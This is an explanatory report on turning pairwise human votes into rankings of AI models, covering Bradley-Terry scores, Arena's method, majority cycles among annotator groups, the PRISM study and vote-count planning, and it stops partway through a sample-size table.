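# Ranking AI models from pairwise human preferences when groups of annotators disagree

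## How pairwise votes become a ranking of models

A common way to compare AI models is to show people two models' answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. A statistical procedure then turns many thousands of these votes into a ranking, usually a list with one score per model. This approach suits requests that have no answer key, such as a request for a poem or advice. However, the ranking can depend on who votes if different groups, such as younger and older people or English and Japanese speakers, like different things in an answer.

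### One vote

Arena, a website where anyone can vote, publishes one of the most widely cited rankings of this kind. It opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Arena said at the time that it began as a doctoral research experiment at the University of California, Berkeley.

In Arena's battle mode, a user types a prompt, meaning any question or instruction, and two unnamed models answer it. The models' names appear after the user votes for one answer (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe two more buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", and an undecided user can also continue the conversation until they prefer one model. The researchers chose comparisons over absolute scores because a large crowd of strangers would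 be unlikely to share one grading standard. This report calls anyone who votes this way, paid or unpaid, an annotator or a voter.

### Win rates and margins

A model's win rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose 1,000 votes between models A and B split into 420 for A, 280 for B and 300 ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives A 570 wins, or 57%. Dropping the ties leaves A with 420 wins out of 700, or 60%. The choice matters in practice because roughly a quarter of the votes on leading models in Arena's text ranking are ties, judging by how much lower the vote counts are in the version Arena publishes without them. Counting a tie as half a win is a common convention, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a public set of such votes, likewise codes a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1.

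With that rule, and with invented votes for a third model C, the three possible pairs look like this:

| Pair | Votes for the first | Ties | Votes for the second | Win rate of the first | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 420 | 300 | 280 | 57% | 0.14 |
| B against C | 450 | 240 | 310 | 57% | 0.14 |
| A against C | 520 | 240 | 240 | 64% | 0.28 |

A model's pairwise win rate against another model is the share of the votes between them that it wins. Its margin is its win rate minus the other model's, so A's margin over B is 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14. Here A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so the clear ranking is A, B, C.

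### The Bradley-Terry model

A table like this soon becomes unmanageable as the number of models grows. Arena's text ranking dated 22 November (Arena, 2026) covers 427 models, which makes 90,951 possible pairs, and voters never compared the models Arena retired years ago with the newest ones. The ranking therefore has to use indirect evidence. If A does well against B, and B does well against C, A would probably do well against C.

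The usual tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model i a single score s_i and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. As the gap grows, the stronger model's chance climbs towards 100% without reaching it.

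Analysts fit the scores to the votes by maximum likelihood. For any candidate set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each vote. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and a computer searches for the scores that maximise it. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, write the same search as minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the likelihood. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so the analyst has to fix one score, for example by setting C's to 0.

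At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With ties counted as half wins, A won 1,210 of its 2,000 comparisons in the table, B won 1,000 and C won 790. Scores of 0.571 for A, 0.286 for B and 0 for C reproduce those totals. With these scores, the predicted win rate is 57.1% for A against B and for B against C, and 63.9% for A against C, so in this case three numbers summarise the table with almost no loss.

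Leaderboards usually print the scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where the probability that model i beats model j is 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)). One unit of s is then about 174 points. A lead of 50 points means a win rate of 57%, 100 points 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. If C is set at 1,000, B scores 1,050 and A scores 1,099. The starting level is arbitrary, and LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls the conversion "purely cosmetic".

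The Elo scale is separate from the Elo method, which adjusts two ratings after each game and so depends on the order of the games. Arena at first reported Elo ratings. It switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). Chiang and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry scores are better for statistical estimation.

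### One score for everybody

A Bradley-Terry fit gives each AI model a single score for all voters. The 1,000 earlier votes between A and B might include 600 from younger people, who chose A 420 times (70%), and 400 from older people, who chose A 150 times (37.5%). A still has 570 wins in total, so the fit still puts it about 49 points ahead. That lead doesn't match either group's votes, since A leads by 147 points among younger voters and trails by 89 among older ones.

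It also depends on the mix of voters. If 300 voters were younger and 700 were older, and each group's preferences stayed the same, B would win with about 53%.

A group (survey statisticians say "stratum") is a subset of annotators or votes that the analyst defines in advance, for example by age, country or prompt language. Here, younger and older voters are groups. The 57% is a pooled result, computed from all groups' votes together.

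### Transitivity and cycles

The second assumption is that preferences are transitive, meaning that if voters prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Any ranking from best to worst is transitive, because whatever ranks above B also ranks above everything below B. However, the majority preferences of real voters may not be transitive.

Change one row of the table. A still beats B with 57%, and B still beats C with 57%, but now C beats A with 55%. This is a majority cycle: a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. (It does not take confused voters to produce one; people who each hold a consistent order can do it between them.)

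The Bradley-Terry model can be fitted to these votes as before. The win totals are now 1,020 for A, 1,000 for B and 980 for C, so the scores rank the models A, B, C, with gaps of about 5 points instead of 50. The fitted scores predict that A beats C 51% of the time, but C won 55% of the votes between them. Readers can't see this contradiction from the ranking alone, because any three different scores can be put in order, whatever votes produced them. Only a perfectly even cycle, such as one in which each model beats the next 57% of the time, would give three equal scores. Collecting ten times as many votes at the same rates would make the scores more precise but wouldn't remove the contradiction.

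A Condorcet winner is a model that beats every other model in head-to-head majority votes, which makes it the most natural candidate for first place. In the original table, A is the Condorcet winner. A cycle at the top leaves no Condorcet winner, because each of the three models loses to one of the others. There can still be one if the cycle is lower down. A fourth model that beat A, B and C would be a Condorcet winner even if those three formed a cycle.

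Besides ruling out cycles, Bradley-Terry assumes that rating gaps add up, so a 50-point lead of A over B and a 50-point lead of B over C make a 100-point lead of A over C. Suppose that A beats both B and C with 51% of the votes, while B beats C with 90%. There is no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner. But if every pair meets equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the models by total wins, and B's many wins against C put it first. A is the better choice for someone who wants the model that most people would choose over any given rival, but someone who cares about the average result against the whole field has a reason to pick B.

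When the votes don't fit the formula, the order can also depend on how often each pair is compared. If A and C in the earlier cycle are compared twice as often as the other pairs, and every vote counts equally, C's wins over A have more influence. The fitted order then flips to C, B, A, even though no voter has changed their mind.

### How Arena computes its ranking

Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others and corrects for this by weighting the votes. In the 2024 method of Chiang and colleagues, each vote is weighted in inverse proportion to the chance that the platform would show that pair, so the scores estimate the result if all pairs met equally often. At that time the platform had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The November 2026 text ranking uses more than 9.2 million votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026)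 records an improved scheme from July 2025 that still weights votes inversely to how often the matchups appear. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that the scores stay unbiased however the platform sets its sampling rates. That is true of the scores Arena has chosen to estimate, those for equally frequent pairs, but no weighting lets a single set of scores reproduce cyclic votes, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

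Besides the models' scores, Arena's current fit can include terms for answer length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages, so that a model gains less from looking thorough. The default text ranking appears to use this adjustment. Since May 2026, the ranking has also used votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into battles. Arena found that these votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one the user had been chatting with, so it added a term to account for each bias.

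Every score comes with a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in which votes were collected. Arena used to compute it by resampling the votes many times and refitting the scores; it now uses a formula that gives nearly identical results. The intervals are based on sandwich standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the win rates don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In that case, the intervals measure the uncertainty of the best-fitting scores, so a narrow interval is not evidence that one score per model describes the votes well.

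Arena's *Ranking method* defines a "rank spread" derived from the intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. The list still gives each model a unique rank by score, so ties show up in the spread instead.

In its list of 22 November 2026, Arena ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A seven-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51%. A slightly earlier version of the list includes intervals. It gives the top two models 1,526 ± 10 and 1,522 ± 5, each with a rank spread of 1 to 3, and the third model a spread of 1 to 8, so any of the three could be first. The leader's interval is wider because it had about 4,300 votes, while the runner-up had almost 20,800.

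More votes will narrow those intervals, but they will come from the same sort of people. Arena's voters are unpaid and self-selected, and according to Arena's *FAQ* they may vote as often as they like. Since September 2025, the site has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. This filters against arbitrary clicking, but it doesn't make the remaining voters resemble any particular population, and the ± beside each score doesn't account for how the voters differ from that population.

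## How groups with consistent preferences produce a majority cycle

A majority cycle can arise even if every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose the voters fall into three groups, and everyone in a group ranks models A, B and C in the same order and always votes accordingly:

| Group | Share of voters | Order | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-first | 40% | A, B, C | A | B | A |
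| B-first | 35% | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C-first | 25% | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | | A, 65% | B, 75% | C, 60% |

A beats B with 65% of the votes (a margin of 0.30), B beats C with 75% (0.50), and C beats A with 60% (0.20). Whichever model a ranking puts first, another model beats it with at least 60% of the votes, so people can reasonably disagree about which one should win. This problem is called Condorcet's paradox, after the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

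The textbook version has three equal groups, so each majority is two thirds. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through it by giving each rater a margin of +1 or −1 for every pair and averaging. Here, the same method gives A a margin over B of 0.40 − 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.30. Each group disagrees with the cycle on only one pair, a different one for each group, so the other two groups outvote it.

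### When the cycle holds

The A-first, B-first and C-first groups make up shares x, y and z of the voters. Only the B-first group prefers B to A, so A beats B with 1 − y of the votes. Similarly, B beats C with 1 − z, and C beats A with 1 − x. These majorities form a cycle exactly when x, y and z are all below one half. If one group exceeds half, its order becomes the majority order. A website that happened to attract 55% A-first voters would therefore report the ranking A, B, C, with no sign of a cycle.

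Some voters may hold one of the other three possible orders: A, C, B; B, A, C; or C, B, A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition for a cycle under any mix of the six orders. A given cycle occurs when, for each of its pairs, the orders that agree with it have a combined share of more than half. In the running example, if a new group ranks A, C, B and the old groups keep their relative sizes, the cycle lasts until the new group makes up one sixth of all voters, when C's support against A falls from 60% to 50%.

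If each voter ranks the models consistently, a three-model cycle requires some voters to hold each of the three orders in the table. Majorities that prefer A to B and B to C must overlap, so some voters rank A, B, C, and the same reasoning applies to the other two orders. Each model is therefore last for some voters. This rules out a cycle if, for example, the models differ only in the length of their answers and every voter has an ideal length, because nobody would then rank the medium-length model last.

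The other limit is on how strong a cycle can be. A consistent voter can agree with at most two of the three majorities that make up a cycle, so the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%. The running example reaches this limit, since 65% + 75% + 60% = 200%.

A cycle can also include four or more models, but Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, three of those models always form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument shortens longer cycles one model at a time until three remain.

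### When voters are not certain

Real voters are less predictable than this. A model's answers vary, and someone who usually prefers A to B will sometimes vote for B. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this, so suppose it perfectly describes each of three equal-sized groups. The groups have the same three orders as before, and in each group the Bradley-Terry score drops by 2 from the first model to the second and by 2 again to the third.

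Within a group, a model beats the next one down with probability 1/(1 + e^−2) = 88.1%, and the top model beats the bottom one with probability 1/(1 + e^−4) = 98.2%. A therefore beats B in 88.1% of votes in the A-first and C-first groups and 1.8% in the B-first group, for an average of 59.3%. By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. The pooled votes form a cycle, even though every group fits Bradley-Terry exactly.

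The size of the gap affects how visible the cycle is:

| Score gap between neighbours | Neighbours, within a group | First against last, within a group | Each pair in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 52.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 59.3% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 65.5% |

The cycle never disappears completely. If t is a group's margin between neighbours, the Bradley-Terry formula makes its margin between first and last 2t/(1 + t²). The pooled margin is then

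(1/3) × (t + t − 2t/(1 + t²)) = 2t³/(3(1 + t²)),

which is positive for every positive t. The reason is that the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. Two groups prefer A to B by one step, and one group prefers B to A by two steps. If two steps were worth twice the margin of one, the votes would cancel. But they are worth less than that, so the two groups win.

A cycle requires larger gaps when the groups are unequal in size. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, and a gap of 2 everywhere, A beats B with 57.9%, B beats C with 66.5%, and C beats A with 53.6%. As the gap shrinks, C's lead over A disappears first, at a gap of about 1.32, where voters choose the better-liked of two neighbouring models 79% of the time. Below that gap, the majority order is A, B, C. It changes to B, A, C once that percentage falls below 64%. The same three groups, in the same proportions, can therefore produce a cycle or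 either of two rankings, depending only on how firmly they hold their preferences.

### Two groups can be enough

When voters are uncertain, two groups can also produce a cycle if they rank the models in opposite orders and one group is more decisive. Suppose 22.5% of voters rank A, B, C with score gaps of 4, and the other 77.5% rank C, B, A with gaps of only 0.4. The first group almost always votes according to its ranking, while the larger group votes for C over B, or B over A, only about 60% of the time.

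| Pair | Decisive group (22.5%) | Mild group (77.5%) | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 98.2% | 40.1% | 53.2% |
| B against C | 98.2% | 40.1% | 53.2% |
| C against A | 0.03% | 69.0% | 53.5% |

Between neighbouring models, the decisive group contributes 0.225 × 0.964 = 0.217 to the pooled margin and the mild group contributes 0.775 × 0.197 = 0.153 in the opposite direction, so the pooled majority agrees with the decisive group. Between A and C, the decisive group's contribution rises only to 0.225, because the group was already close to unanimous. The mild group's contribution almost doubles, to 0.294, so the pooled majority agrees with the mild group instead.

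With these gaps, the pooled majority preferences form a cycle whenever the decisive group makes up between 17.0% and 27.5% of voters, so the example doesn't depend on an exact split. The majority order is C, B, A below that range and A, B, C above it. If the two groups were equally decisive, no split would produce a cycle, because the larger group would win every pair.

Averaging the scores instead of the votes would give a different answer. A's average lead over C is 0.225 × 8 − 0.775 × 0.8 = 1.18, but C wins the vote between them. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) warns that this kind of sign reversal can occur when preferences vary, and attributes it to the nonlinear Bradley-Terry curve.

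### Why the two orders must be opposite

For three models, no other pair of orders can do this if each group's margin between its first and last choices is at least as large as its margin between either pair of neighbouring choices. Statisticians call this condition strong stochastic transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that it would be expected if choices depended only on the models' positions along a single scale, and the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that Bradley-Terry satisfies it.

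To prove the claim, suppose one group ranks A above B above C. Let p, q and r be its margins for A over B, B over C, and A over C, each multiplied by the group's share of the voters. By assumption, neither p nor q exceeds r. We now consider each order the other group could have.

- **A, B, C.** The groups agree on every pair, so the pool has the same order.
- **A, C, B or B, A, C.** In the first case both groups put A on top, so A beats both rivals. In the second, both put C at the bottom, so C loses to both. Neither leaves room for a cycle of three.
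- **B, C, A.** Both groups prefer B to C, so the only possible cycle is A over B, B over C, C over A. Let u be the other group's weighted margin for B over A and v its weighted margin for C over A. B and A are at opposite ends of its order, so u ≥ v. The cycle needs p > u and v > r. But then p > u ≥ v > r ≥ p, which is impossible.
- **C, A, B.** Both groups prefer A to B, so the only possible cycle is the same one. Now let u be the other group's weighted margin for C over B, which are at opposite ends of its order, and v its weighted margin for C over A. Again u ≥ v. The cycle needs q > u and v > r, which gives q > u ≥ v > r ≥ q, also impossible.

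Only C, B, A is left, and the example above shows that it works.

Without the assumption about margins, two groups of equal size can produce a cycle even when their orders are not opposite. For example, the first group might prefer A to B in 90% of comparisons, B to C in 60%, and A to C in 60%, while the second prefers B to C in 60%, C to A in 70%, and B to A in 70%. The first group's order is A, B, C and the second's is B, C, A. Pooled together, they prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons, B to C in 60%, and C to A in 55%. The first group breaks the assumption because its margin for A over C is smaller than its margin for A over B.

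An age group or a country could easily look like that, because its members disagree too. A group in which 50% rank A, B, C, 30% rank C, A, B, 10% rank B, C, A and 10% rank A, C, B would produce exactly those first three percentages. So the proof applies to groups of like-minded people, and applying it to demographic groups without checking their margins is risky.

### Prompts can play the part of groups

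The same arithmetic works if the three groups are kinds of prompt instead of people. Suppose one person ranks the models A, B, C for code, B, C, A for advice and C, A, B for stories. If 40% of their prompts ask for code, 35% for advice and 25% for stories, their votes will produce the same 65%, 75% and 60% majorities as the running example. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* models this by giving each user a separate set of scores for each task, and Bradley-Terry holds only for a given user on a given task. Splitting the votes by age or country therefore won't necessarily remove a cycle.

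*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example where the majority preferences within one group form a cycle. English-speaking users prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with 80% of the votes. Spanish-speaking users agree on the first two pairs but prefer C to A, also with 80%, which creates the cycle. The pooled votes form the same cycle whenever English speakers are in the minority. For example, if English speakers make up 40% of the pool, C beats A with 56% of the votes.

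The Spanish group's cycle is too strong to come from a mix of consistent preferences, though. Its three win rates add up to 240%, but the total for such a mix can't exceed 200%, even if voters are uncertain and follow Bradley-Terry. If all three pairs were compared using the same mix of people and prompts, some individuals' preferences would have to form a cycle on a single kind of prompt.

### One person can cycle alone

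One person's choices can form a cycle without any carelessness. For example, someone might prefer the shorter of two answers unless the longer one is at least 10 points more accurate. Model A gives the shortest answer and scores 80 for accuracy, B gives a longer one and scores 85, and C gives the longest and scores 90. This person picks A over B and B over C, because the longer answer is only 5 points more accurate each time. They pick C over A, because the difference is 10 points. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes the general pattern, in which different aspects of the same objects decide different comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists it as a way for Bradley-Terry to fail, separate from disagreement between annotators.

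One person can also produce a cycle by judging answers on several qualities. If someone ranks three answers A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for tone, and prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities, they will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) study a model of this kind in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*. Three qualities are enough for cycles of any strength and length, and for any set of win rates among three options. They also prove that a model that allows cycles can't have a concave log-likelihood. Bradley-Terry has this property, which makes it easy to fit because the search for the best scores can't get stuck on a local peak.

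Material for such cycles is not hard to find. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) searched UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It looked for sets of answers that form a cycle if different qualities decide different pairs, and built four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. Because the search was for cycles, we can't infer much from those numbers about how often a person would switch between qualities in that way.

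*Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It uses measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters, three at a time, and found a cycle among models in 51 subjects. This count is generous, because a subject was included if any of the 20 possible trios of the six measures produced a cycle, but it suggests that cycles are easy to create by combining accuracy with efficiency.

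AI judges can also have several orders. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes some of the apparent inconsistency in language models' choices to a mix of coherent orderings. Its example uses the orders A, B, C and B, C, A. By the proof above, these two can't produce a majority cycle over many votes if the model follows each one strictly. But if the model answers each pair only once, and picks an order anew for each pair, its three answers will form a cycle up to a quarter of the time.

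Pairwise votes alone are often not enough to distinguish these explanations. If every voter had an independent 65% chance of choosing A over B, 75% of choosing B over C and 60% of choosing C over A, the totals would match the running example without any groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that identifying the underlying types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers.

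### How often random rankings cycle

The classical way to ask how common cycles are is to assume that each voter picks a ranking at random, with every order equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations are cycles, or 5.6%. For a very large number of voters, the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published the answer in 1952. The chance that there is a Condorcet winner is

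3/4 + (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3) = 91.2%,

which leaves 8.8% for a cycle. Formulas collected by Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, put the chance of having no Condorcet winner at 17.5% with four options and 25.1% with five. They also prove that it keeps rising towards 100% as options are added.

A small panel judging many options has the same problem. In *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, Sauermann (2022) found how fast the chance of a winner falls as options are added, for any fixed odd number of voters. With three voters and n options, the chance of a winner is about 2.78/√n, which is about 13% for the 427 models in Arena's November 2026 text ranking.

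Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari show that, for three options, a Condorcet winner is least likely when voters are split equally among the three orders of the running example, not when their rankings are uniformly random. Three voters drawn from such an equal split produce a majority cycle 22% of the time, and a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of voters grows. With the running example's unequal groups, three voters produce a cycle 21% of the time, and 101 voters do so about 98% of the time.

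Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this line of work to language models. They asked whether a single set of scores, such as the reward scores that developers use in training, could match every majority preference among people ranking n responses to a prompt. Without ties, this is possible if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They proved that with at least three voters and random rankings, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

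For an odd number of voters, a bound of this kind follows from dividing the responses into separate sets of three. Under random rankings, each set independently has at least a 1-in-18 chance of forming a cycle. With 100 responses there are 33 sets, so the chance that none of them forms a cycle is at most (17/18)^33, or about 15%. But most of these cycles could be far down the list, where they would matter much less than a cycle at the top.

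### Why real preferences are not random

Liu and colleagues themselves call the uniform assumption "strong and often unrealistic". It means no model is better than any other, so a new frontier model and one from 2023 would each win half the votes between them. With many voters, chance then decides every majority, and the 8.8% is the probability that three near-ties form a cycle. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari's results imply that if the true preferences are not tied, a large enough sample will reproduce the population's majorities, whether or not they form a cycle.

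Another version of the theorem allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a weight, and voters build their rankings from the top by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses in proportion to their weights. The chance of a cycle still approaches 100% as more responses of similar quality are added and the number of voters stays fixed, but the constants depend on the number of voters and the range of weights. In this model, the chance that a voter prefers one response to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. With enough voters, the majority would prefer the response with the higher weight in each pair, so any cycles between responses of different weight would disappear. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect cycles when a few people judge many responses, but a weak reason to expect them at the top of a ranking with millions of votes.

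Cycles are rarer when voters share standards. In *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) consider voters whose rankings vary around one common order, with larger departures less likely. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the top option in that order is the Condorcet winner approaches 100%. Sauermann similarly argues that groups of friends can usually agree on a holiday rental because some options are simply better.

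Organised disagreement can produce more cycles than random rankings would, as in the running example, but only if the groups' orders fit together in the right pattern. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, found no more cycles than random rankings would produce on any of nine criteria, and significantly fewer on four. Its conclusion that the designers did not split into factions goes too far, because factions can disagree without producing cycles. If half of the voters always rank A, B, C and the other half always rank C, B, A, the two factions disagree about every pair, but any odd-sized sample will have a majority for one order or the other and so will never show a cycle.

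## Choosing who votes and which models they compare

The designer of a ranking has to decide whose preferences it should describe before collecting votes. A hospital choosing an assistant for its doctors needs doctors' votes. A company with customers in Japan and Brazil needs votes from both countries, in proportion to its customers there. Without this decision, "the better model" may have no meaning. In the earlier example with two age groups, A beats B if 60% of the voters are younger and loses if only 30% are.

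The target population includes prompts as well as people, because someone may prefer one model for code and another for advice. A public website collects votes from whoever visits, on whatever prompts they enter. A paid study can choose both the people and the prompts, but its participants may not ask what they would ask at home.

### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents the first large study to link voters' profiles to their ratings of AI models. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The UK and US samples had about 300 people each and were matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 national studies with quotas, so that the countries with the most workers on Prolific didn't fill all the places. All the participants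 spoke English, and white, Western and educated people were still over-represented.

Each participant filled in a survey and then held up to six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. Four models, drawn at random from 21, answered each opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. Four scores give six pairwise comparisons, and the researchers counted a difference of 5 points or less as a tie. They told the models to keep answers to about 50 words or less so that length wouldn't sway the ratings.

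The ranking is based on an imagined community that uses one model at a time. The community repeatedly meets a randomly drawn challenger and switches to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins. A model's score is the share of time the community spends with it in the long run, which is higher for models that win more. Unlike a Condorcet winner, these scores exist even if the majorities form a cycle.

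The rankings depended on who took part and what they talked about. Random samples of 100 people gave noisy results, with the scores spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 fell 4 places among US participants, llama-7b fell 7 places in Asia, and mistral-7b rose 7 places in Africa. The model zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 did the opposite.

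Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because the researchers picked out each model's largest rise and fall, and each region supplied only a fraction of the 1,246 people in the data used for ranking. Better evidence of real disagreement comes from 40 cases in which two or more participants rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt. The gap between the highest and lowest score in these cases averaged 35 points. Eight people gave the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores ranging from 21 to 100. When one person rated two identical answers, the median gap was 1 point. Part of the 35-point gap may come from people using the slider differently, a problem that head-to-head votes avoid.

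Kirk and colleagues also applied their method to Chatbot Arena's votes on the 14 models that both datasets covered. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models did better. The prompts, the voters and their reasons for taking part all differed, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered most.

### Who chooses the model and who has to use it

PRISM also tests what happens when some people choose a model for others. The researchers drew random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched US participants, and samples of 100 that included only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. Each sample chose the model it rated highest on average. The researchers then checked how the whole US sample had rated that model, and how participants who were not male, not white, or under 45 had rated it.

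Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Samples of men made worse choices for the US participants as a whole than mixed samples did. Samples of white participants made better choices for the whole population than mixed samples did, but left non-white participants worse off, a loss that doesn't show in the overall average. The UK results were similar. An important weakness of the experiment is that the groups also talked about different things, so a model could lose among non-white participants because of their topics rather than their tastes.

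Even the most popular model was US participants' favourite only 45% of the time when its answer was on the screen. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to suit everyone, which seems right, but the 45% doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner. With four answers to choose from, a model with no advantage would be the favourite only 25% of the time. If one model is the favourite 45% of the time against three equally good rivals, and choices follow the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to several options, it would win 71% of the votes head to head against each rival.

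### What later work found in the same data

Voters can disagree only about differences that appear in the answers they compare. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue that the answers in the PRISM dataset were too alike to reveal some of the main differences in people's values. They had an AI judge pick whichever PRISM answers better fitted a given value, such as traditional or secular beliefs, and then trained models on those choices. The trained models beat the originals on that value only about as often as expected by chance. When the researchers instead used deliberately varied answers to the same prompts, the trained models won around 70–90% of the time.

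The judge made the choices in both cases, so the answers caused the failure, not the voters. Similar answers aren't a flaw in the data when ranking existing models, since users would get the same answers. But the ranking may then understate how much the groups' preferences differ. For example, religious voters can't choose a religious reply to a question about grief if every model gives a secular one.

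*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 took part. They compared four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. They preferred the two versions trained on PRISM's ratings to both the original and a version that received a description of the user. But training on each person's own ratings added little to training on everybody's. This could mean that people's tastes overlap, or that PRISM has too few ratings per person to learn from. *Drift* (2025), another study of personalisation, describes its maximum of 50 instances per user as too few to model one person's preferences reliably.

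*PRISM-X* also repeated the experiment with the language model GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants reproduced the overall order of the four versions, but they predicted a person's choices much less accurately than that person's own repeated choices did. A designer who needs to know how groups differ can't yet replace human participants with simulated ones.

### Which groups to recruit

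A group is worth recruiting if its members might prefer different models than other groups do and if someone will use its result. Age and country are easy to ask about, but people who share them can still disagree. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people in five countries and found that participants' values varied widely within each one. Expertise, occupation or what people use a model for may therefore matter more than demographics.

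*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowd workers on MultiPref, a dataset in which two people from each group judged the same pairs of answers. In 2,885 cases, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these cases, but both ranked the six models in the same order.

That order may have stayed the same only because there were so few models. Changing from experts to crowd workers typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, in either direction. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing place, and with twenty it would be almost certain. The estimate assumes that the models are evenly spaced and that their win rates shift independently, but even without these assumptions, the choice of voters matters more when the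 models are closer together.

The designer should choose the groups before seeing the votes, since someone who tries enough ways of dividing the annotators afterwards will find groups that appear to disagree. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a proportional sample gives it only 10% of the votes, which may be too few to draw conclusions about it. Recruiting equal numbers from the small group and the other 90% fixes that, and the designer can then weight the votes back to 10% and 90% for the pooled result. However, 1,000 votes weighted this way would give a pooled result only about as precise as 610 votes from a proportional sample. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) took group recruitment further than PRISM, with 23,404 participants and 22 demographic groups.

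### How many votes each pair needs

The number of votes depends mainly on how small a difference the ranking has to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard approximation. Lee measures a model's lead as its win rate minus 50%, half the margin used here. With the margin m as defined earlier, the formula becomes

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)²/m²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it is real (80% power). A 53% win rate is a margin of 0.06, so n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.06², or about 2,200 votes.

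| True win rate | Margin | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
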